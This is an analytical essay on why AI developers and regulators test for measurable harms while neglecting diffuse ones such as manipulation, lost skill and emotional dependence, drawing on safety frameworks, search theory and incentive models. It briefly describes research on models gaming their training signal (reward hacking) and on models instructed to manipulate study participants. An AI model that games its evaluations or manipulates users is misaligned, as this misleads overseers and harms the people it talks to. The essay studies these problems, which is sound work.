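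Measurability affects what Anthropic tests. One of its thresholds covers the automation of research in any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Its other reasons are that current models are probably strongest in this field and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

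Even this more tractable threshold is hard to apply. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. The alternative is that AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If developers normally use 3 times as much computing power each year and make their methods 3 times as efficient, the combined gain is:

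normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81 times

The second year's gain is 81 because developers fit two normal years into one, and yearly gains multiply. The threshold still depends on judgement, even though its numbers are precise, because Anthropic has to decide how much of the doubling came from automation and how much from other causes, such as hiring more people.

### What regulators require

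The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires every developer who signs it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This applies even if the developer has no good test for them. Prandi and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by 22 capabilities and tendencies from a separate list in the Code, which covers features that can give rise to such risks.

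Signatories also have to list other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, using general research, what they know about the model and similar ones, and information from regulators. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. In principle, this procedure could include diffuse harms, because a harm doesn't have to be sudden or easy to measure to qualify.

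The procedure depends heavily on the developer, though. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the EU Code and a Californian law, covers exactly the four risks that the Code lists. OpenAI describes consulting academics, industry bodies and governments but does not list the risks it considered and rejected, so an outsider can't tell whether it decided that lost skill was not systemic or never considered it.

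The four risks are not an independent check on developers' priorities either. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that companies' safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. If regulators and developers list similar risks, that may be partly because regulators started from developers' work.

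OpenAI's new framework covers manipulation, which the company had removed a year earlier, but OpenAI does not assess it in the same way as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Each of those three risks has three tiers of capability. For cyberattacks, a model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources, a model in the middle tier can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and a model in the top tier can attack many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory".

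Immature science can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and published them anyway. The EU Code and OpenAI's framework both include nuclear weapons, but the framework's two higher weapons tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI repeats that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. For both manipulation and nuclear weapons, regulators put a hard-to-measure risk in scope, and OpenAI promised further research but set no specific threshold.

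OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses many manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for influence operations, because they depend on fake accounts and real audiences, which are hard to reproduce in a test, and investigators can look for suspicious patterns across many users. But monitoring can't inform the original decision to release a model. It is also less suited to gradual manipulation in private conversations, where there may be no campaign to detect. OpenAI also has no risk tiers for manipulation, so it has not stated how manipulative a model would have to be for the company to hold it back.

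OpenAI sometimes acts without a conclusive measurement. It says in the same framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It could do this only for risks that already had a threshold.

### How other developers handle manipulation

Anthropic's and Google's lists differ from OpenAI's. As of December 2, Anthropic's current policy was version 3.4, in force since July (Anthropic, 2026). Google's latest is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April. The table compares the thresholds in both with those in OpenAI's two frameworks.

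| Risk | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tiers | Thresholds | Thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | In scope, no specific tiers | None | Same thresholds as biological and chemical |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tiers | None | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tiers, under loss of control | Threshold | Thresholds |
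| Misaligned or uncontrolled models | Research only | Exploratory tiers | Threshold | Lower-level threshold |
| Manipulation | Excluded | In scope, no tiers | None | Exploratory threshold |

None of the four has a threshold for lost skill or emotional dependence, but a developer may still test for a risk that has no threshold. Anthropic has none for cyberattacks, which are comparatively easy to test, yet it reports cyber tests in its system cards. It also tested Mythos 5.1 for manipulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic prioritises most, and the company deals with additional legal requirements in separate documents. Google has one threshold for severe harm from all four kinds of weapon and doesn't explain how it would measure the nuclear part, so the threshold doesn't show that Google has solved the problem of classified information.

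Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model would reach the threshold if it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough to cause severe harm. Like OpenAI, Google calls its work on this risk exploratory and says manipulation tends to do harm more slowly than other risks. But OpenAI uses speed to help decide whether to track a risk at all, while Google uses it to decide how strongly to protect a manipulative model from theft. Google's account of how it identifies risks doesn't require them to be measurable, but Google still developed a test for manipulation.

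*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured each participant's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group got material that did not involve AI, the second talked to a model that had a goal but no explicit instruction to manipulate, and the third talked to a model that the researchers had told to manipulate them. Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them, for example by making choices in a simulated investment exercise, before debriefing everyone.

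This design separates efficacy, which is whether the model changes what people think or do, from propensity, which is how often it tries manipulative tactics. A test of replies alone would mix them up. The researchers measured propensity by counting the tactics in the transcripts. A model can do a lot of damage even if it rarely tries these tactics, and frequent attempts may convince nobody. Models used the most manipulative tactics when explicitly told to. They were least effective on health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred.

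A model's success in one area did not predict its success in another. This makes the risk harder to measure, because a reassuring result on supplements provides little evidence about investments, let alone elections. Google has to choose which high-stakes contexts to study, and harm in a context it leaves out could go unnoticed even if every study it runs is excellent.

There is also a large gap between these results and Google's threshold. The studies measure changes in individual participants in a controlled setting, and King cautions that behaviour there doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. The threshold concerns harm on a severe scale. To judge whether the results imply harm on that scale, Google would need to estimate how many people a manipulator could reach, how long the effects would last and how well society would resist. Adding participants would make the laboratory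 results more precise, but it wouldn't provide any of these estimates.

Ethics also limits how realistic the test can be, and the limit is tighter for worse harms. Researchers can let someone lose money in a simulated investment, but they can't push a participant into a ruinous real one. King reports that Google is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs, and plans to extend the work to audio, video and AI agents. Google has also published the materials, so other developers can run the same studies before they release a model. OpenAI therefore can't justify its preference for monitoring by saying that nobody knows how to test for manipulation before release, though it could still question how much such tests reveal.

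## When leaving a harm untested is reasonable and when it is a bias

Every developer has limited time and staff before a release, so some harms will go untested. An evaluator can reasonably leave out a harm because the same effort would achieve more elsewhere, much as doctors who can't treat everyone at once start where treatment will do the most good. Leaving it out because it is awkward to score is a bias. Either reason may lead to the same published list of tests, so to tell them apart, a reader has to ask how much the evaluator would have achieved by putting the same effort into the missing harm.

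### A rule from naval search

In 1946 Bernard Koopman wrote up the US Navy's work on the similar problem of how to divide a limited search between two areas of sea when the target could be in either. Engler (1970) explains the reasoning in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*. A ship's path is partly random, so the ship sometimes crosses water it has already searched. If the path is divided into many short stretches, each with the same small chance of detecting the target, the chance that all of them miss shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer.

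Testing a model is similar, because new prompts often turn up failures that earlier prompts had already found. Suppose a harm has expected size H (how likely it is, multiplied by how bad it would be), an evaluator spends x units of effort on it, and a is how easily testing finds it. Then:

harm left undetected = H·exp(−a·x)

Each unit of effort finds 63% of the remaining harm if a is 1, but only about 10% if a is 0.1. We assume for now that the developer fixes everything the tests find, so the residual risk is the harm left undetected.

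The next small bit of effort reduces the harm at this rate:

a·H·exp(−a·x)

If the rate is higher for one harm than for another, the evaluator should move effort to the harm with the higher rate. This lowers that harm's rate, because the evaluator makes the easy discoveries first, and raises the rate for the harm that loses effort. Moving effort stops helping once the rate is the same for every harm that receives effort. A harm should get no effort if even its starting rate, a·H, is no higher than that shared rate.

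*Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates* (Nakai, 1987) states the same rule for an object hidden in one of several boxes. *Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) applies it to software, replacing H with the expected number of faults in each module and adding a weight for how much each module matters. In one example, Huang and Lyu divide 50,000 hours of work among ten modules and estimate that the number of faults would fall from 514 to 172.

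### Misallocation and misreporting

Take an easy harm with H = 100 and a = 1, a hard one with H = 300 and a = 0.1, and 3 units of effort. If x units go to the easy harm, the rates are equal when:

100·exp(−x) = 30·exp(−0.1·(3 − x))

Taking logarithms gives 1.1x = 1.504, so the easy harm should get about 1.37 units of effort and the hard one about 1.63. The table compares this split with some others.

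| Effort on easy harm | Effort on hard harm | Easy harm left | Hard harm left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 300 | 305 |
| 2 | 1 | 14 | 271 | 285 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 22 | 258 | 281 |
| 1.37 | 1.63 | 25 | 255 | 280 |
| 0 | 3 | 100 | 222 | 322 |

Although the hard harm is three times as large, an evaluator who tested only for it would do worse than one who tested only for the easy harm. Under the rule, the first 1.2 units of the budget should go to the easy harm, so an evaluator with less than that would be right to test for nothing else. The exact split matters very little. An even division does almost as well as the best one, and moving a single unit from the easy harm to the hard one achieves most of the possible gain.

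If the evaluator tests only for the easy harm and reports only what the tests cover, readers see 5 units of remaining harm when there are 305. The bad split of effort accounts for 25 of the 305, since the best split would still leave 280. The report omits 300. Misreporting is a separate error from misallocation, and here it is about twelve times as large. It is also much easier to correct, because the evaluator can add a line to the report without running another test.

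If the hard harm has H = 40 instead, its starting rate is 4. The rate for the easy harm is still about 5 after it gets all 3 units, so giving the hard harm none is right. But 45 units of harm remain, so a report that shows only 5 is still badly misleading about the risk, even though the testing decision was right.

Judging developers only by their scores on the easy harm also gives them an incentive to choose a worse plan. With H = 300, the best split leaves 25 units of that harm instead of 5, so the developer with the better plan looks five times worse.

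Readers rarely know a or H, but they can often ask, more roughly, whether the last round of tests on the familiar harms found more than a first attempt at the missing one would have. In the example, the third unit of testing on the easy harm finds about 9 units of harm, while a first unit on the hard one would find 29 if H is 300 and 4 if H is 40. Leaving the hard harm untested is therefore a mistake if H is 300 but reasonable triage if H is 40. If a developer's fifth jailbreak test found almost nothing that the first four had missed, lack of time is a weak reason for not testing for emotional dependence.

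### Rewards for the work that people can measure

Even evaluators who understand the rule may not follow it if their managers reward something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers paid this way would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the model, this can happen even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

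When the measurements are exact, the best reward for the measured task comes down to:

reward = B1 − B2·d

The best reward for an extra hour on the measured task is B1 − d × B2, where B1 is the value of that hour, B2 is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. Suppose a safety team's extra hour on refusal tests is worth 10 and an hour spent studying dependence is worth 8. If each extra hour of refusal testing takes half an hour from the work on dependence, the best reward is 6. If it takes a full hour, the best reward is 2. If it takes a full hour and the work on dependence is worth 12 an hour, the best reward is −2, so the manager would do better to discourage extra refusal tests than to reward them.

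Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an extreme case, in which the unmeasured task is essential and a worker can freely shift effort between it and the measured one. A home builder, for example, may finish on time but work so carelessly that the house is worthless. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to focus entirely on speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. This works only if the builder will do some careful work without a bonus. Similarly, a fixed salary wouldn't help if evaluators would study dependence only when rewarded for it.

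The conclusion also reverses if doing one task makes the other easier. If collecting conversations for a refusal test makes it easier to study dependence, for example, d is negative and the manager should reward refusal tests more. The problem is worst when the two kinds of work compete for the same people in the same weeks, as they probably do just before a launch.

They also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could set up a separate team for harms that are hard to measure and not judge it by how many tests it completes. This would protect the team's time, but managers would still have to set its budget.

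### How a skew becomes a drift

Evaluators get better at testing the harms they already cover, because they reuse prompts, automate the grading and learn which results to distrust. This raises a for those harms, but under the search rule it often shouldn't make the skew grow. Suppose practice doubles a for the easy harm, from 1 to 2. With H = 300 for the hard harm, the best plan now gives the easy one 1.05 units instead of 1.37, because less effort is enough. With H = 40, the hard harm should now get about 1 unit, whereas before it rightly got none. A good reason for leaving a harm untested can therefore stop applying as other tests improve.

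The skew can still grow if developers plan one release at a time. Suppose a developer has only 1 unit of effort for each release. Testing only for the easy harm is the best choice for any single release and leaves 337 units of harm, but nobody gets practice with the hard harm, so a stays at 0.1. Now suppose the developer could instead use one release's effort to build a better method that raises a to 0.5. That release would have 63 more units of harm, because the developer would run no tests. For each later release, spending the whole unit on the hard harm would leave 282 units, which is 55 fewer. After two later releases, the method would have prevented more harm than building it added, but a manager who looks only at the next launch would never build it.

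Nakai analyses this kind of choice for a single search of a set of boxes, in which the searcher can spend time either looking or getting better at looking. When time is short compared with how quickly the searcher can improve, it is best to start looking at once. With more time, it is better to improve first. The best plan never spends time on getting better at searching a box that the searcher won't open. This means that evaluators who decide not to test for an AI harm also tend to decide against learning how to test for it, whereas early attention to toxicity led people to develop better tests for it.

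The untested harm may also grow. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to an AI system in training instead of a worker. The developer cares about many qualities, but the training signal covers only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the trained system puts too little effort into the qualities the signal leaves out.

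To see how large the effect could be, suppose two qualities matter equally, the signal covers only one, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The developer would want half the effort on each. If the signal and the developer's real aims have equal influence on the model, the quality the signal misses gets 20% of the effort. If the signal has 80% of the influence, that quality gets about 4%. H for the untested harm is then larger partly because nobody tested for it.

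This argument applies when developers train models to do well on the tests, or on something close to them. A test used only to check a finished model creates much less of this pressure. The argument also assumes that improving one quality takes effort away from others, but some kinds of training improve several at once.

Wang and Huang identify another source of drift in AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or an email account. Failures can come from a single tool or from a pair of tools, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools. If every pair matters, an agent with 10 tools has 55 possible sources of failure to test, and one with 100 tools has 5,050. Running 5 tests per tool would cover 91% of them for the first agent and 10% for the second. In their model, coverage falls towards zero as tools are added even if most pairs don't matter in practice, as long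 as a fixed share of them do and the number of tests grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

### Why numbers win arguments

An unmeasured harm is also at a disadvantage when people discuss the results. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe called this the "dwarfing of soft variables". He was criticising a proposal, by a lawyer and a statistician, to show jurors how to combine statistical evidence with their other suspicions. In their example, the knife used in a murder has a palm print like the defendant's, and one person in a thousand has such a print. By the proposal's calculation, a juror who had thought there was a 25% chance that the defendant used the knife to kill should raise that to 99.7%.

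Tribe pointed out that the calculation left out some obvious possibilities. The killer might have worn gloves or wiped the knife, and someone might have framed the defendant. If there is a 10% chance that the killer would leave no matching print and a 10% chance of a frame-up, the answer drops to 75%. Tribe suspected that the two authors, both experts, had overlooked the frame-up because it was hard to fit into their formula. He argued that putting numbers on only some of the important factors could cause more mistakes than using no numbers.

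He was writing about jurors, and he accepted that professionals with enough time and training might avoid the mistake. Staff who decide on releases have more training than jurors, but perhaps not much more time. Like the 5 units in the search example, the print is accurate but incomplete, and it draws attention away from a much larger quantity that nobody has calculated.

People also choose numbers to protect themselves. Porter (1996) argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that experts turn to strict rules and numbers when outsiders don't trust their judgement. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways and was required by a 1936 law to show that the benefits of a flood-control project exceeded the costs. Electricity companies and railroads, which saw the projects as unfair competition, sent people to congressional hearings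 to attack the Corps's figures. A rival agency with its own methods reached a different answer about a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two agencies fought over the project for more than a decade. Officials eventually concluded that the way to avoid such fights was to make everyone use the same method to calculate benefits.

If Porter is right, public distrust of AI companies could make the skew worse. A developer can defend a refusal rate by pointing to a procedure, but if it judges that a model is "probably making users dependent", critics can ask who decided that and why. The critics of the Corps had a point, though, because its officials had a lot of discretion and the congressmen who oversaw them wanted projects for their own districts. The same concern applies to AI developers, so relying more on their judgement isn't a complete answer.

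### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a man looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them elsewhere. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how a group of perfectly rational people can end up doing something similar.

In their model, several people each choose among projects of unknown value, then see what everyone found and choose again. In one example, five people choose among five projects, each with a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. With no information at the start, they all try different projects and then move to the best one, and each can expect about 14.6 over the two rounds. Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth only 3.6 on average, and the chance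 of finding something better for the second round doesn't make up the difference. So everyone picks the known project twice and gets 12, although each would like somebody else to explore.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. When the researchers revealed a gem of middling value at the start, groups earned about 5% less than with no information and were 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem. Revealing a poor gem made no significant difference. The researchers found a similar pattern in genetics. Diseases for which scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak early leads.

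An existing benchmark can have the same effect as the middling gem in the experiment. It is useful enough that no single developer gains much by looking for something better, particularly if others can copy what that developer finds. The effect disappeared when only one person could profit from each mountain, which suggests that regulators or customers could encourage new methods by giving developers little credit for repeating a test that everyone else already runs.

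The comparison fits the choice between test methods better than the choice between harms to test. The players needed only one good gem, so a ruby was a partial substitute for a diamond. But a good test for toxicity doesn't make up for the lack of a test for emotional dependence, because people can suffer both harms. The streetlight model can therefore more easily explain why developers stick with a mediocre test for manipulation than why they don't test for it at all. Whether any of these mechanisms accounts for the actual gaps in AI testing is an empirical question.

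### When nobody knows the size of the harm

The search model depends on several assumptions that often fail for AI. One is that effort produces findings from the start. De Guenin (1961) noted in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* that the exponential formula suits many military searches but has definite drawbacks elsewhere. A year-long study of skill loss may reveal almost nothing in its first month. If a useful study needs 4 units of effort and the evaluator has only 3, devoting 1.63 to it would be a waste. The right choice is then to leave the harm untested and report all 300 units of it as remaining.

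Another assumption is that finding a harm removes it. Huang and Lyu assume that programmers fix each fault as soon as they find it and introduce no new ones. This is optimistic for software, and much more optimistic when an evaluation finds that users are losing skills, because the developer may not know what to change. An evaluator can allow for this by counting only the harm that the developer could fix. If that is half of the hard harm in the example, its starting rate falls from 30 to 15, which still justifies some testing.

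The most serious problem is that H may be unknown. Huang and Lyu could assume that evaluators had data on past failures in each module and could estimate the numbers from them, but evaluators have little comparable data on diffuse harms, partly because they haven't tested for them.

The rule still works under uncertainty because H is an expected value. A 10% chance of a harm of size 3,000, and otherwise no harm, gives H = 300, and the evaluator should divide the effort as if the harm were certain to be 300. The rule fails when informed people can't agree even roughly on the expected value. In the example, the hard harm deserves some testing if H is above about 50. If one expert says H is 40 and another says 300, they disagree about whether to test for the harm. They may still settle this without agreeing on a figure, by asking only whether H is above 50, which is a form of break-even analysis.

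The model also undervalues early studies of poorly understood harms. It counts only the harm that testing finds and the developer fixes, but a rough study might also show whether H is closer to 40 or 300, which would improve later decisions about what to test. This is a reason to spend more on studying such harms than the formula suggests, at least until the estimates stabilize.

Tribe's warning also applies to H. An evaluator who writes "300" for an unmeasured harm may give a guess more authority than it deserves. But leaving the harm out of the total has the same effect as writing 0, which is also a guess and usually a worse one. The evaluator could instead report that 5 units remain from the harm they tested and between 40 and 300 from the one they didn't.

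## Whether difficulty of measurement explains the gaps

A developer may leave a harm untested because it is hard to measure, but other reasons are possible. A bad result could embarrass the company or cost it sales. The harm may seem minor compared with others, no law may require the test, the government may dislike the subject, or nobody may want to pay. These explanations often overlap, so the most useful cases are those where some apply and others don't, such as an easily measured harm that developers still neglect.

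### What developers report about social harms

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed data, with figures updated for a conference in 2026. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 other sources, nearly all by outsiders, from 0 to 3 on each of seven dimensions. A source gets 0 for a dimension it doesn't cover, 1 for a vague remark such as "we check for bias", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to understand it properly.

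Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. (An earlier version of the paper gave 0.72 and 2.62.) The comparison is biased toward third parties because Reuel and colleagues searched for outside studies of each dimension, so a study that ignored privacy didn't get a 0 for it, whereas a developer's report did. Without the zeros, the reports that developers published at release average about 1.7, by a rough calculation from the paper's tables, which is still well below 2.64.

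| Dimension | Developers' release reports that covered it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

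The figures for the two kinds of cost are generous, because a developer could score 1 just by naming its hardware or stating how long training took.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people, five of them at for-profit companies, whom they found through their own contacts. They showed the interviewees charts of the trends and asked what explained the trends. Ten interviews can't establish how common a reason is, but they can confirm that some developers act on it.

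An interviewee at a start-up gave the measurement explanation almost exactly, saying that sensitive content had attracted more data collection and better metrics, while the other dimensions were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". The interviewee added that sensitive content is also easier to define once evaluators settle on a cultural background. But the interviewee put awareness first and metrics second, which suggests that sensitive content became easy to measure partly because people already cared about it. An academic explained the same pattern differently, saying that companies worry about their reputations and that their managers already understand the risk of toxicity.

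The outside evaluations help separate the two reasons. Academics and non-profits mostly don't sell chatbots, so an offensive reply doesn't embarrass them the way it would a company. Yet 51% of the outside evaluations concerned sensitive content, about three times as many as for bias, the next most common dimension. Ease of measurement can explain that focus, whereas a company's fear of embarrassment can't. This is probably the study's best evidence for the measurement explanation, but it has weaknesses. The search terms for sensitive content were broad, including "culture" and "harm". A leaderboard that tests many models also adds many evaluations to the count, and academics may have followed public interest in toxic chatbots.

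Difficulty of measurement explains the gaps in privacy and working conditions less well than it first appears. Reuel and colleagues attribute developers' silence on both to a lack of reliable methods. But outsiders published 162 evaluations of privacy, so usable methods exist, and developers have better access to their own models.

Outsiders published nothing on working conditions because they can't see the contracts. But a developer can find out what its contractors pay moderators and how many hours they work, and Reuel and colleagues list several existing standards for judging such jobs. A developer could report wages without new research, though psychological harm to moderators would take more work to measure. The interviewee from the start-up said that most moderators live in poor places, so their suffering is "often not measured, not accounted for". If that is right, the harm is unmeasured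 because companies neglect it.

### Environmental cost

Estimating the emissions from training a model requires the energy the hardware used and the carbon intensity of the local electricity supply. Free software can produce an estimate from the type of hardware and the running time. Precise estimates are harder to make. A non-profit developer told the interviewers that some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose where their data centres are. Still, many developers that once reported environmental impacts in some detail later stopped. The table averages Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores over each year, weighted by the number of models.

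| Year of release | Models | Environmental cost | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The eightfold fall in reporting over three years is too large to be explained by emissions becoming harder to measure. The numbers for 2022 are small, and part of the fall could come from a change in who was releasing models, since academic and non-profit developers report environmental costs in more detail than companies do. Comparing models from the same company avoids the second problem. Google scored 2, 2 and 1 on environmental cost for Gemma, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which anyone can download. It scored 0 at release for Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, its closed commercial models from the same period. Google could presumably measure energy use equally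 well for both, but it had more to lose by publishing details of Gemini, which might help competitors or attract criticism.

Meta's reporting score for bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4 in April 2025, less than two years later, while its environmental score was still 3. Tests of bias had not become harder to run in that time either.

The interviewees mostly blamed incentives and politics. One at a for-profit company said the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

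Reporting partly recovered in the last quarter of the data, July to September 2025. The average across all seven dimensions rose from 0.28 to 0.66. Bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, while environmental cost fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few thorough developers could account for the recovery. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that reporting only gets narrower.

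None of this directly concerns the harms that are hardest to measure. Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on people and society, such as lost trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because those depend on how companies deploy a model. They also passed over some more detailed lists of harms as difficult to operationalise. These choices are sensible for a review of 434 sources, but they made the review's scope depend partly on what the reviewers could assess. The study can show that developers neglect some harms that are fairly easy to measure, but not why they neglect lost skill or emotional dependence, because the reviewers didn't look for tests of either.

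### An expensive test that people paid for

Difficulty of measurement isn't decisive, because researchers do run realistic trials of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology, even though such trials are hard to run. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The trial involved 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the ordinary internet or the internet plus leading AI models, and gave them a series of laboratory tasks with minimal guidance. Assessors who didn't know which group a participant was in judged the results.

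Participants with AI completed the core tasks 5.2% of the time, compared with 6.6% for those without, which is not a significant difference. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That cost is between METR's estimates for building two leading biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, a bigger problem than money. *Latest from the FMF* describes a large study of the same kind that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is funding with the non-profit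 Sentinel Bio.

The severity of the risk explains this spending much better than ease of measurement. Hong and colleagues note that AI companies and governments rank biological risk among the most important emerging risks to study. The comparison with lost skill is uncomfortable for developers, because a trial of whether two months with an AI assistant weakens people's writing or arithmetic would need no biology laboratory and much less safety supervision. Such a trial wouldn't settle what happens over years, but it would be much better than 15-minute sessions.

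Difficulty still affected how often and how soon anyone got an answer. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and METR counted four new frontier models during the trial alone. The results describe models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker, cheaper benchmarks for each release in between, so most routine testing would rely on benchmarks even for a risk that everyone takes seriously.

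The trial was difficult only because it was slow and expensive. Everyone could agree on whether a participant had completed a task. The trial is therefore strong evidence that cost and delay don't rule out a test, but it provides little evidence about whether we can test for harms that people can't agree how to define, such as lost autonomy.

### Law, politics and funding

Legal duties push developers towards evaluating severe risks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks", and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. A developer under this law will spend more on testing for weapons risks and less on testing for bias, regardless of which is easier to measure.

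But the law doesn't explain the whole pattern. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to rate which risks are covered in about 1,000 governance documents, most of them from the US federal government. Privacy was among the five risks covered most often, yet only 17% of developers' release reports covered it. This may be because many of the governance documents are proposals with no legal force. Environmental harm and the centralisation of power were among the five risks the documents covered least often. The repository suggests that coverage may depend on whether technical or legal frameworks for a risk already exist, so difficulty of measurement could also influence what lawmakers write.

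Politics set the scope more clearly in the UK. When the government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

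The AI Security Institute dropped bias, one of the easier harms to test, and kept some of the hardest, which is the opposite of what ease of measurement would predict. Tens of thousands of ready-made questions exist for testing bias. The institute still lists risks from AI that manipulates or "imperceptibly" influences people, and risks that emerge as AI systems interact with the economy and society. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes findings on persuasion, and reports that more than a third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support or social interaction.

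It is harder to tell whether the motive was politics or severity. Experts quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* worried that the government was turning from safety to national security. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the announcement mostly described what the institute was already doing. Nobody involved gave difficulty of measurement as the reason.

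The institute has limited influence on developers in any case. It can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them, and finds that developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside groups appear in the system cards of several developers, and developers help to fund some of them. The rest of these groups' funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

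Because funding is so concentrated, a few people's views about which risks matter can affect a large share of outside tests. This concentration also helps explain why outsiders seem to have two different sets of priorities. Groups that work with developers, such as METR and the UK institute, often test for severe risks such as biological weapons. Reuel and colleagues left these joint evaluations out of their data for that reason. The outsiders in their data, who mostly work uninvited, test for offensive content and bias.

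Funding and measurement may also reinforce each other. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes funders who base their decisions partly on benchmark scores. If so, they have less evidence to act on when a harm has no benchmark, and the work that could produce that benchmark is harder to fund. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper maps who influences whom and doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

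### Easy or hard, tested or neglected

If ease of measurement alone decided what gets tested, two of the four cells in this table would be empty.

| | Tested | Neglected |
|---|---|---|
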